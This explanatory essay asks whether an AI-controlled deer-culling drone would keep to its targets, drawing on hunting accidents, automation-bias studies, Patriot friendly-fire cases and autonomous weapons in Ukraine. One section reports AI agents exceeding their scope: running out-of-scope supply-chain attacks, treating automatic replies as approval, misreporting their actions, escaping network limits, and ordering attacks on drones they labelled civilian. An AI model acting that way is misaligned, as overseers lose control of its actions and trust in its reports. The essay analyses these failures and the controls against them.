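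The official records also leave out most mistakes. Wisconsin DNR's *Hunting incident reports* define a reportable incident as one in which a firearm or arrow injures or kills someone. A hunter doesn't have to report shooting at a person and missing, or aiming at a person and realising the mistake before firing. A drone can record every object it labels as a deer, including the ones it doesn't shoot, so it could appear to make more mistakes than a hunter only because more of its mistakes are recorded.

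Even with a fair comparison, drones would need to fly for about ten million days without killing anyone to show, by the rule of three, that they probably match a rate of one death in 3.4 million days. A thousand drones flying every day would take about 28 years to do that.

Drones are also more likely than hunters to repeat one another's mistakes. If one hunter mistakes a kneeling man for a deer, another hunter with different eyes and a different view may not. A thousand drones with the same detector may all make that mistake whenever they meet someone kneeling in a brown coat. They could go several years without an accident, perhaps because they work only in summer, and then shoot several people in the first cold week before anyone grounds them. An average accident rate hides this risk. However, an update that fixes the fault can reach every drone at once, while hunters have to learn one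 by one.

### The drone finds the deer and a person shoots it

Professional hunters already use drones to guide human shooters. RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, interviewed Jordan Munn, whose company removes deer and other pests for regional councils. In one recording, deer appear bright white on the thermal image from his drone. He directs a hunter on the ground towards them, and the hunter shoots. "We haven't yet got guns on them," Munn says of the drones, although he thinks an armed drone would work very well if it could be made safe and legal.

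Shooting Times' *DJI Matrice 4T Drone Review 2026* (2026) describes a similar use in Britain. Its reviewer flew a thermal drone over his deer ground from November to April and found it valuable for counting and assessing deer and for recovering wounded ones. The review is one user's opinion, not a measurement of how often he identified deer correctly.

In this arrangement, the hunter identifies the animal and takes the shot from the ground, with a different view from the drone's. A warm stone that looks like a deer from above may be easy to recognize as a stone from the ground. The drone pilot may also notice a person behind the deer whom the hunter can't see, which could help prevent the line-of-fire accidents common in Texas and Pennsylvania.

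But the pilot's message can also mislead the hunter. After hearing that there are two deer behind the scrub, he expects to see deer there, and Wilson and Bridges blame this kind of expectation for many fatal mistakes. The hunter's check is most useful if he would still notice that the pilot was wrong.

Otago Regional Council has tried a different arrangement with invasive pines. One drone uses image recognition to find the trees, a person checks the results, and a second drone sprays the trees with herbicide. The person has plenty of time to check because pines don't move, but a deer may leave within seconds, so whoever approves a shot has to decide much faster.

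### Cadets with and without AI labels

People who work with a machine may also show automation bias, the tendency to rely on a computer's output even when other evidence contradicts it. The farmer might make an error of commission, such as approving a shot at a calf because the screen labels it "deer", or an error of omission, such as failing to look for a child because the drone has raised no alarm.

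The Australian Army funded experiments on whether labels from vision AI, software that marks and names objects on a screen, change decisions to shoot. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, describes two rounds in 2024 with trainee officers, 54 in the first and 27 in the second. Each participant played a gunner protecting soldiers on a reconnaissance mission and watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds. In every clip, a stranger appeared and took out either a weapon or a harmless object. Participants could shoot by clicking a mouse, and were supposed to shoot only if the stranger had a weapon.

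In some clips the stranger held a rifle or a camera, and in others a gun or a phone. The researchers also varied the stranger's clothing or gender. Some clips had a correct label, some a wrong one and some none. The researchers made the labels themselves to imitate a real system's. After the labels had no effect in the first round, the researchers blurred and darkened the video for the second, expecting people to rely on the labels more when they couldn't see well.

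The labels made no statistically significant difference in either round. With clear video, the participants decided correctly in 78.6 per cent of cases with a correct label, 78.2 per cent with no label and 75.9 per cent with a wrong one. With blurred video, they did slightly better with wrong labels (72.2 per cent) than with correct ones (69.4 per cent), probably by chance.

This is some evidence against automation bias, but the conditions made it unlikely to appear. When a label appeared, it was wrong about half the time, and many participants said they stopped trusting the labels after the first mistake they noticed. They also had time to look for themselves. A farmer whose drone has been right every day for three months has much more reason to trust it. The experiment was also fairly small. A rough calculation that treats each decision as independent suggests that decisions could have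 been as much as ten percentage points better with correct labels than with wrong ones without the difference being detected in the first round.

The participants' own mistakes are more worrying. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues estimate that, with clear video and a wrong label, a participant had a 94 per cent chance of deciding correctly when a stranger in military clothing held a rifle. When he held a camera, the chance was only 32 per cent, so most participants would have shot him. With blurred video, it fell to 20 per cent. The researchers chose an unusually shaped camera because soldiers meet unfamiliar objects in real operations.

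Elsewhere in the study, the researchers conclude that participants hesitated to shoot. They report that participants were right 96 per cent of the time when they should have held fire and 69 per cent of the time when they should have shot. These figures contradict the estimates for the camera. The two would agree if 96 per cent were instead the share of decisions to hold fire that were right, and 69 per cent the share of decisions to shoot that were right. In that case, about three in ten shots were at someone unarmed, even with clear video.

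The participants were nevertheless very confident, even when they were wrong, and they were more confident with blurred video than with clear video. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues see the participants' reliance on their own judgement as a reason to keep people involved in decisions to use autonomous weapons. The results support this only in part, because a supervisor who ignores the machine can't benefit from it when it is right. The participants resisted wrong labels, but correct labels didn't reliably stop them from shooting people who were holding cameras.

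### When approval is more than a signature

The benefit of a human check depends on how many of the drone's errors the supervisor catches. In the earlier example of the farmer's hillside, the drone flagged nine deer and 100 other objects in a week. If a supervisor approves all the deer and rejects 95 of the other objects, wrong targets fall from 100 to five, and precision rises from 8 to 64 per cent. If half of the wrong targets also look like deer to the supervisor, 50 remain. If the supervisor approves everything, all 100 remain.

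The check is most useful when the supervisor has information the drone lacks. A hunter on the ground has another view of the animal, and a farmer may know that his neighbour's calves are in the field. Someone who sees only the drone's thermal image, with a box marked "deer" on it, has much less information. It would probably help to show the supervisor the image without the label first and ask what is in it.

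Checking twice is of little use if the same expectation affects both checks. Wilson and Bridges describe a pharmacist who was used to adult doses and misread an infant's prescription, adding a zero. She looked the dose up in a reference book, made the same mistake again, and the infant died. In Wisconsin in April 2026, a mentor on a youth turkey hunt knelt in front of a three-year-old and helped to aim and fire at what looked like a turkey. They hit another mentor and a seven-year-old. The three-year-old was too young to be a real check on the adult's judgement.

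The supervisor also needs enough time to decide and must be free to say no. Having a person trigger each flight of the pigeon drone did no harm, because the pigeons usually stayed put. With deer, any delay may lose the chance to shoot, so the supervisor is under pressure to approve quickly. A supervisor in charge of 20 drones would have even less time for each decision. People may also prefer to go along with the machine because doing so lets them share the blame if something goes wrong, a tendency that Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues call moral buffering.

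A better detector can make the supervisor's job harder in one respect. If one in three flagged objects is not a deer, the supervisor has a reason to look closely at each. If only one in 1,000 is not a deer, he may approve hundreds of deer in a row before the detector flags a child, and by then he may hardly be looking. Telling him to concentrate may not be enough. Wilson and Bridges cite a review of human use of automation in which training and instructions failed to remove such biases.

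The farmer can test whether a supervisor checks the images before approving them. With the weapon disabled, someone can mix in images of calves, stones and people, all wrongly labelled "deer", and count how many of the mislabelled ones he rejects. If these appear as rarely as real errors would, the test will also show whether he still pays attention after a long run of deer.

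## Whether AI models keep to the targets they are given

A drone that correctly labels a calf and still attacks it has violated its deer-only limit, a failure that better cameras would not prevent. An observer on the ground could not distinguish this from mistaken identity, but the drone's records can show whether it logged the animal as a calf or a deer. People often call this kind of failure disobedience, though the word doesn't imply that the machine wanted anything.

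### Rules in code and rules in words

The simplest drone for shooting only deer combines a detector with a fixed rule. The program fires only if the label is "deer", the score is above the threshold, and a separate check finds no people. The detector may be wrong, but if the code has no bugs, the program won't fire at anything labelled "calf". A programmer can read the whole rule and test it on every combination of labels.

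A general-purpose AI model has no fixed rule limiting it to deer. The farmer types an order in plain language, such as "chase deer off the beans, but leave the lame hind alone", and the model plans how to carry it out. A fixed rule couldn't handle the exception for the lame hind. But the order is only one of the model's inputs, along with the pictures and the battery level, so the words "only deer" can make an attack on a calf very unlikely, though not impossible.

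Training can also teach a model to disregard limits on its targets, because developers often reward a model for results. Suppose a drone earns one point for each deer it drives off and loses c points if it does so with a walker close by, but the scoring program detects only a fraction q of these violations. Driving off a deer near a walker then raises the drone's score on average whenever q × c is less than 1. If the program detects one violation in 20, the penalty must be more than 20 points for violations to lower the score on average. The reward for GUARD, the deer-chasing drone designed for Minnesota, has no such penalty.

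A well-known story about a military drone follows the same logic, but the events never happened. In 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who headed AI testing at the US Air Force, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. In his account, the drone killed its operator when the operator refused permission to strike. After it began to lose points for killing the operator, it destroyed the tower that carried the operator's messages. DroneDJ's *When bloodthirsty AI drone 'killed' its human operator during tests* reports the Air Force's denial that it had run any such simulation. The conference organisers added a correction to their own account, describing the story as a "thought experiment" (reproduced in Willison, 2023).

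The story is therefore not evidence of how drones behave. It also depends on a strange design, in which the drone can fire when nobody responds. If the weapon needed new approval for each shot, killing the operator would stop the drone from earning points.

### Civilian drones in a simulated attack

*Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (Acharya, Goyette and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which AI models each commanded four drones defending an area on a flat, computer-generated field. Every three or five simulated seconds, the model received the positions and speeds of the objects in view, with a picture of each, and gave every drone a task. A drone could guard the area, scout, ram an object (which put both out of action), or join another drone in surrounding and capturing an object.

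Each game had between one and four unidentified objects, at least one of them a hostile drone. Each object had a 70 per cent chance of being a hostile drone and a 15 per cent chance each of being a bird or a civilian drone. The civilian drones were hard to tell from the hostile ones, because both were quadcopters and differed only in details such as colour, markings and build.

Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash played 80 games each. Together they acted against birds at most once in the 240 games, but each sent drones against civilian drones dozens of times or more. Gemini did so most often, 134 times, although it completed only about 15 captures and rammings, compared with about 100 for Claude and about 46 for GPT-5 Nano.

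These counts can't be turned into error rates. At the stated odds, 80 games should contain only about 25 civilian drones, so Gemini's count of 134 must include repeated orders against the same ones, or orders to several drones at once. Acharya and colleagues also don't report how many of the civilian drones each model left alone.

They do publish some of the one-sentence reasons the models had to give for each order. The table summarises one reason from each model for each of three pictures of civilian drones.

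| Picture | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 Nano | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Called it hostile, ordered an interception | Called it a threat, ordered ramming | Called it civilian, ordered a capture |
| Second | Noted civilian markings but was unsure, ordered ramming | Called it a threat, ordered ramming | Called it hostile, ordered a capture |
| Third | Called it a harmless civilian drone, ordered a capture | Didn't identify it, ordered ramming | Called it hostile, ordered a capture |

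In five of the nine cases the model misidentified the target, and in one it gave no identification. In two others, the model called the drone civilian and then ordered its capture in the same answer. Gemini's stated reason was to "preserve assets and score higher". In the remaining case, Claude ordered the second drone rammed "to resolve the ambiguity", treating doubt about the target as a reason to destroy it rather than to abstain.

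The examples are not a random sample, and elsewhere the same models correctly left civilian drones alone. A model's stated reason for an order may not be what produced it. The instructions also didn't forbid attacks on civilian drones. They described such attacks as a waste of a drone's time, and the scoring did not penalize them. The simulation therefore shows that a model can correctly label a drone as civilian and still order an attack on it, but not how often a model would break a clear prohibition.

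All three are small, cheap models released in 2025, and much stronger ones now exist. A stronger model would probably misidentify fewer pictures, but it might not be any better at holding back. In a version of the simulation without pictures, a short program with fixed rules captured more attackers per game than four of the five language models it was compared with, so this kind of job may not need a general-purpose model.

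### Software agents that exceed their instructions

The evidence on stronger models comes mainly from AI agents, models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves. A user or tester sets an agent's scope, meaning what it may do and to which systems. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported that every model it had tested on cybersecurity tasks sometimes attempted out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited actions to reach its goal. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6 per cent of tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

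AISI then tested GPT-6 Astra, a more capable OpenAI model, in a simulation before its release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that in 29.2 per cent of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) against software outside the scope of its task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent of runs, and the older GPT-5.5 in none. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

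Some of these attacks clearly weren't caused by a misunderstanding of the limits. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* describes runs in which Astra wrote in its reasoning that an action was out of scope, then took it anyway. Its reasons included that the action was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. Astra also often asked for permission, and an automatic reply told it to use its best judgement. Help Net Security reports that Astra sometimes took this as approval even after noting that the reply was probably automatic.

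Astra looked much safer than its predecessor in OpenAI's own test of whether models exceed their scope, although it looked much more dangerous in the other test. OpenAI gave the models difficult or impossible tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its scope 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra, Its Most Advanced And Aligned AI Model Yet* (2026). The two tests used different tasks, and a model can learn to keep to one kind of limit without learning to keep to another. OpenAI later added a warning to its safety report on the model, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

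OpenAI then decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October 2026. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and authorisation. The model also didn't always disclose accurately what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* adds that it had become less likely to give up before finishing a task. A model trained to be persistent may treat a limit as another obstacle, and Jain said it was hard to get a model to push through obstacles while staying within its scope.

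The problem has persisted. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. According to its safety report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model scores about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of this kind but is more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes good test results less reassuring.

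It is sometimes hard to tell whether an AI model has misidentified a target or disobeyed its instructions. AISI disclosed that during one of its cybersecurity tests, agents had acted without authorisation against real people and organisations. One of the agents ran on Anthropic's model Mythos 5. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the agent noted that the website it was using was probably real. Yet the agent apparently still mistook the software developers there for part of the exercise, and so for permitted targets.

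### What carries over to a drone

The percentages don't apply directly to a deer drone. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such attacks, and Astra may have behaved differently because it detected signs of a simulation. A software agent can also take thousands of different actions over several hours, while a deer drone chooses among only a few. The findings hardly apply to a drone that consists of a detector and a fixed rule, but they are relevant if a general-purpose model plans the drone's actions or if developers have shaped its behaviour with rewards.

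In the tests, the agents mostly crossed limits that kept them from finishing a task. This suggests that the drone is most likely to break limits that stop it from shooting deer, such as the boundary with the neighbour's field when the deer are just beyond it, the need for approval when the farmer is slow to answer, and the order to hold fire when someone is walking close behind a stag. A reward for results gives it little incentive to shoot a stone or a sleeping dog, because doing so does nothing to protect the beans.

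A test in a field with plenty of deer and a few calves would therefore miss the most likely failures. The farmer would learn more by disabling the weapon and giving the drone a job it can't finish within its limits, such as driving off deer that stay beside a footpath full of walkers. A separate detector should record what each object is before the planning model chooses an action. Otherwise, the only record of what the drone recognised may be the model's own account, and GPT-6.1 Astra's accounts weren't always accurate.

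A run of clean trials might show little about how the model would behave in other situations, as the two tests of Astra suggest. The model might also behave differently with its weapon disabled if its inputs reveal that it can't fire.

More careful wording can help. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that OpenAI suggests telling the model to check with the user before any irreversible or destructive action. Shooting is both, so this would be a sensible instruction for an armed drone, but like the original order, it would work only if the model followed it.

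### Geofences and firing locks

The alternative is to put the limit outside the model. SecurityBrief UK reports that after the incident in its own tests, AISI began to review those tests so that containment wouldn't depend on a model keeping to its limits. On a drone, for example, a geofence makes the drone stop or turn back at a boundary, whatever the planning model orders. A firing lock is a separate device between the computer and the weapon that blocks every shot unless its own conditions hold. If the planning model orders a shot from the neighbour's field, the lock stops the weapon from firing.

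This works well for conditions that a simple device can measure, such as place, height, time of day and number of shots. A lock that allows two shots a night limits any failure to those two shots, whether the cause is a warm stone, a bug or a model that doesn't follow its orders. The lock can also require the farmer's approval for each shot. The approval should go directly from the farmer's handset to the lock and expire after a few seconds. If the planning model passes it on instead, the model might treat some other message as approval, much as Astra did with the automatic reply.

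A lock on a drone's targets is a guarantee only if the model can't override it. In Acharya and colleagues' simulation, a filter adjusted each drone's movements to keep it a safe distance from other drones, even if that meant overriding the language model's orders. But when the model ordered a drone to ram a target, the filter stopped enforcing the minimum distance from that target. The filter had no information about whether the target was hostile or civilian, so it couldn't block an order to ram a civilian drone.

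An external limit can also have a gap or be missing. Claude models broke into real systems during tests in which they had been told they had no internet access. Anthropic found that a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be offline got through a gap in its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. On an armed drone, an alert that slow would come after the shooting, so the lock has to block a forbidden shot before it is fired. The farmer has to check that it does by ordering forbidden shots with the weapon unloaded.

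A geofence needs a margin too. A drone flying at 15 metres a second that takes one second to react and then slows by 5 metres a second every second travels another 37.5 metres before it stops. The boundary in its software must be at least that far inside the real one, plus an allowance for position errors. If the drone loses its position signal, the lock should block all shots. A geofence limits where the drone flies but not where its bullets go, so the lock would also have to limit the direction of fire.

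Inside the fence, the drone still has to choose its targets, but a smaller area leaves fewer things it can hit by mistake. On the farmer's hillside, the drone wrongly flagged 100 of 10,000 objects a week. In a fenced strip with only 100 non-targets, it would wrongly flag about one a week. If five of the ten deer came to the strip, about 82 per cent of the drone's targets would be deer, compared with 8 per cent on the hillside.

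A lock that checks only place and time can't distinguish a deer from a dog, so it will allow a shot at the farmer's dog if the dog is lying among the beans during permitted hours. A lock could also have its own detector and block any shot at something not labelled as a deer. This would stop a planning model from attacking an animal it had identified as a calf, but the lock's detector could still make some of the same mistakes as the model's.

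## Weapons that chose targets in tests and in war

Armies have used weapons designed for a narrow class of targets for decades, and official inquiries have closely examined a few of their mistakes. The best documented involve the Patriot, an American air-defence system that tracks objects by radar and fires missiles at them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its task was to shoot down ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, the Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft, although it could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar. Aircraft were therefore non-targets, as calves are for the deer drone. Even so, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft 11 days apart, killing three crew members.

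### A Tornado that flew like a missile

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes how this happened. The Patriot's computer classified objects partly by how they flew and partly by whether they answered a radio signal called IFF (identification friend or foe), to which friendly aircraft reply automatically. The Tornado's descent matched the computer's profile of an anti-radiation missile, and the battery received no reply. The Patriot crew saw a symbol on their screen for such a missile heading straight for them and, with about a minute to decide, fired.

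The profile was very broad because it covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The British board of inquiry thought it should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. A broad profile matches more kinds of missile but also more aircraft, just as a mine triggered by the weight of a vehicle can also be set off by a cow.

The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF did not reply because it had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit may not have displayed. Ground crew had checked the equipment before take-off, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight. A procedure existed for aircraft with a broken IFF, but the crew could follow it only if they knew theirs was broken. The Patriot treated the missing reply as a sign of an enemy. A deer drone that relied on walkers to carry radio beacons would have the same weakness if it took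 a missing signal to mean that nobody was there, because a walker may not notice a flat battery.

The Patriot crew broke no rules. Their training had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and spent little time on false alarms. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they also had poor information about what else was in the air. The board believed that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because its flight path was changing. A drone that only chases deer could likewise correct a mistaken label by observing its target for a few more seconds.

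*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed IFF and found that the crew had fired within existing procedures. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but it counted those rules among eight contributory factors. A limit on targets can fail even when everyone follows it, if the people who wrote it didn't allow for a friendly aircraft whose IFF isn't working.

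The second case, on 2 April, involved more people. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises Central Command's findings. A Patriot battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala for an Iraqi missile and reported it to a command centre, which also recorded it as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the supposed missile was heading towards it. Each unit's report made the others more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

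The matching reports were weaker evidence than they seemed, because two Patriots tracking the same aircraft with the same kind of radar are likely to make the same mistake, just as a drone can misclassify one warm stone in frame after frame of video. The published summary doesn't explain why either battery misclassified the jet. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that soldiers also violated standard launch procedures, but it gives no details, so the misclassification may not have been the only error.

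### Two wrong shots in 41,000 flights

These mistakes look very rare compared with the number of aircraft in the sky. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights during 30 days of war, and Patriot units wrongly fired on two of them, or about one in 20,000. Up to 62 Patriot units could each have seen many of those flights, and the board puts the number of possible sightings in the millions. If there were two million, the units fired wrongly once per million sightings, which would meet even a limit of one error per million objects.

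The batteries also engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, successfully in eight cases and probably in the ninth. Counting the two aircraft, two of the 11 engagements (18 per cent) were against the wrong kind of target. The system almost never fired at an aircraft, but friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to 1, so even these rare errors made up a large share of its engagements. The same problem arises on a hillside where sheep far outnumber deer.

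The Defense Science Board thought that such automatic operation would be needed against heavy missile attacks but did not suit this war. It recommended that operators be more involved and have more control. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* reports that crews were no longer allowed to put their launchers in fully automatic mode. But people had launched the missile at the Tornado and ordered the shots at the F/A-18, so requiring a human decision was not enough by itself. Operators also needed time, a better view of the airspace and practice at recognising false alarms. Without these, automation bias would lead them to accept the computer's label.

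People can make the same kind of mistake without such a label. In a third incident, the pilot of an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy missile system.

### One strike on a Swedish test range

The Patriot crews made the final decision themselves, but a drone tested in January 2026 on a snow-covered range in Karlskoga, Sweden, chose its own target. The drone belonged to a programme run by the arms maker BAE Systems Bofors, and the Swedish company Scaleout Systems supplied its AI software. According to TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, the drone found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* reports that the search took about 200 seconds and the whole mission less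 than 320.

People had chosen the range, set the limits of the mission and pressed a button to start it. A pilot stood ready to take over but didn't need to. TechRadar reports that the drone stayed connected throughout, although it could complete the mission without a connection. The test therefore didn't reproduce the most worrying situation, in which a drone has chosen the wrong vehicle and nobody can call it back.

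Within those limits, the Swedish drone's software did more than the Harpy, which attacks a radar signal that matches its library. The software compared several possible targets and ranked them by value, using criteria that people had set. Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* describes the ranking as based on the mission's requirements and on data gathered in flight.

Published accounts are vague about what else was on the range. Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) lists a missile launcher vehicle, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle as the three types of target for a test at Karlskoga. Tom's Hardware treats that test as separate from the public demonstration with BAE Systems Bofors, but Scaleout's chief executive told TechRadar that a flight at the same temperature (−18°C) took place at the demonstration. The test and the demonstration may therefore be the same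 event, with the engineering vehicle standing in for one of the three types. None of the accounts mentions a civilian lorry, an animal or a person on the range.

If all the objects were military vehicles, the drone had no chance to make the most serious kind of mistake, which is attacking something civilian. Similarly, an accurate count of red deer in a park that holds only red deer doesn't show that a drone can tell them from other species. A ranking also doesn't show that the drone would hold back when there is no valid target. A drone that attacks the best match on its list may attack a tractor if the list contains nothing better, unless a match must also meet some minimum standard. Testers could check this by flying the drone over a range with tractors, ambulances and no valid target, where it should return without attacking.

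One success is also almost no statistical evidence that the drone is reliable. After a single flight with no wrong strike, the calculation behind the rule of three gives an upper limit of 95 per cent on the rate of wrong strikes. If there were four objects on the range, a drone choosing at random would have picked the right one a quarter of the time.

Scaleout publishes some measurements. For example, its software estimated the target's position to within one or two metres. That accuracy matters for avoiding stray force, but it doesn't show whether the software identified the target correctly, and the company gives no rate of wrong labels. It acknowledges that heavy fog made detection harder for its models, and that camouflage or new kinds of target make a model that isn't updated less accurate over time.

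Scaleout proposes frequent retraining as a remedy. In TecnoAndroid's *Scaleout Systems*, the company's chief executive, Andreas Hellander, says that a model trained in a desert won't work well in a city, and describes releasing several new versions in a single day or operation. Retraining may well improve the average result, but each version could make mistakes that the last one didn't, and an army would have no time to observe each version in thousands of encounters.

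### Steering and selecting in the Russia–Ukraine war

Accounts of autonomous drones in the Russia–Ukraine war often confuse drones that steer themselves with drones that also select their targets. A drone that only steers itself flies to a target that a person has chosen, usually taking over for the last few hundred metres, where jamming may cut the radio link. It can still miss and hit a bystander, but a person has at least looked at the target and judged it to be, for example, a tank.

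The best-supported reports from the first years of the war in Ukraine describe drones that steered themselves to a target. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published by the American think tank CSIS, draws on dozens of interviews with manufacturers and Ukrainian officials and covers events up to about the end of 2024. It found that drones could recognise objects, track them and fly the last stretch by themselves, but typically did not find, select and attack a target without human involvement. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, equal to about 0.5 per cent of the nearly two million drones it built that year.

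Scientific American's *Lethal AI Weapons Are on the Rise. What's Next?*, first published in April 2024, quotes a stronger claim by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns against AI weapons, that Ukraine had already moved to fully autonomous ones. The disagreement is partly about what "autonomous" means. CSIS notes that Ukrainian sources often use the word for any unmanned system. In December 2024, for instance, dozens of ground robots and drones attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with no infantry, but people operated the machines remotely.

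More recent reports describe drones that select targets. Most of the cases in the table come from a 2026 commentary by McAuliffe, a specialist in weapons technology. The last comes from a drone maker's interview with the magazine *New Scientist*.

| Case | What people chose | What the software reportedly chose | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian drone, November 2025 | A tank | The path to it, after the radio link failed | Hit the tank |
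| Russian V2U, from early 2025 | When and where to launch | The target | No count of hits or mistakes |
| Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | The general area | The final point of impact | Killed three civilians at a petrol station |
| Ukrainian drone in Crimea | Not described | The target | A former defence minister's claim of use, with no count |
| Ukrainian quadcopters, about 2024 | A defined area | The targets | The maker inferred kills from bodies found later |

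The evidence on the V2U comes from wreckage examined by one side in the war. Ukrainian analysts found a computer running AI software in drones they had recovered, and McAuliffe reports that versions from late 2025 had no equipment for outside communication. The missing equipment is good evidence that nobody could steer those drones or call them back after launch, but weaker evidence that they chose their own targets, since a drone without a radio could also fly to fixed coordinates. The AI software makes target selection more likely, but analysts can't tell from a wreck what the drone flew past before it struck, or how often others like it struck the wrong thing.

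The petrol station strike is the most serious of these reports for civilians. McAuliffe describes the drone as partly autonomous, because operators chose the general area and the software chose the point of impact. She names no investigation or original source and doesn't establish what went wrong. The software may have mistaken a civilian vehicle for a military one, or it may have correctly hit a military target nearby and killed bystanders. The operators may also have wanted the drone to hit petrol stations, in which case a better detector wouldn't have saved anyone. Each possibility requires a different remedy, and an outsider who knows only the number of dead can't tell which one happened.

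The clearest claim that machines have selected and killed people concerns the Ukrainian quadcopters, but the evidence for it is thin. craigssmith's *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* relays what Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told *New Scientist*. He said that in a test two years earlier, his drones flew towards the front and switched into an AI mode called "Terminator", in which they searched a defined area and attacked what they found. They sent back no video, and nobody could watch or veto an attack. AI Directory, relaying a report by Ars Technica, adds that people later checked the area with piloted drones and found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers. The team concluded that the autonomous drones had killed them.

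Soldiers die at a front line for many reasons, so finding two bodies doesn't establish which weapon killed them. A search for bodies can miss a wounded person who crawled away, or a drone that hit an empty vehicle. No one knows how many people or objects the drones passed without attacking, so no one can calculate precision or recall. Kokhanovskyy also sells drones, which gives him a reason to present the test as a success. His account is credible evidence that someone tried this, but it gives almost no information about whether the drones attacked only enemy soldiers.

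craigssmith points out that commanders can more easily justify such a weapon on a stretch of front that civilians have left, because they can assume that anyone moving there is hostile. The civilians' departure raises the base rate of soldiers but doesn't make the drone any better at recognising them. If 95 of the 100 people in the area are enemy soldiers, a drone that attacks everyone there has a precision of 95 per cent but kills all five civilians.

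The two armies also define human control differently. Ukrainian guidelines, as McAuliffe summarises them, require a person to verify the target before the final attack. Russia considers a weapon to be under human control if a person can set its parameters or switch it off, even if no one checks each strike. Under the Russian definition, a farmer would be in control of an armed drone once he had set its boundary and specified deer as the target.

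### Targets that deceive the detector

Deer can be hard to see, but unlike enemy soldiers, they don't try to fool a drone's detector. Soldiers set out decoys that look like tanks and disguise real tanks as something else. A detector's average error rate in a test is therefore a poor guide to its error rate in war, because the enemy will look for the cases in which it fails and produce more of them.

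Suppose a road holds 10 tanks and 30 inflatable copies, and the detector flags 90% of each. It flags 9 tanks and 27 copies, so only a quarter of its targets are tanks. Raising the threshold is unlikely to help much, since a good decoy scores about as high as a real tank. Attacking a decoy wastes a weapon, and if the decoy is beside a house, the attack can also kill the people inside.

Camouflage lowers the scores of real tanks. An army can find more of them by lowering the threshold, but then more tractors and lorries also score above it. The enemy may also move soldiers in ordinary lorries, which gives the army a reason to add lorries to the target class. How the enemy hides its forces therefore affects how much danger the army's drones pose to civilians.

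CSIS reports that AI software counters decoys and camouflage that can deceive the human eye, but it gives no figures. It also lists camouflaged targets among those that current systems have difficulty tracking. Both could be true if the software recognises older decoys but not new ones, since CSIS adds that the models need continual new data from the battlefield. Scientific American notes that researchers have also made neural networks mistake an aircraft for a dog by making tiny changes to a picture. Such changes are harder to make on a muddy tank than in an image file, but an enemy can make repeated attempts.

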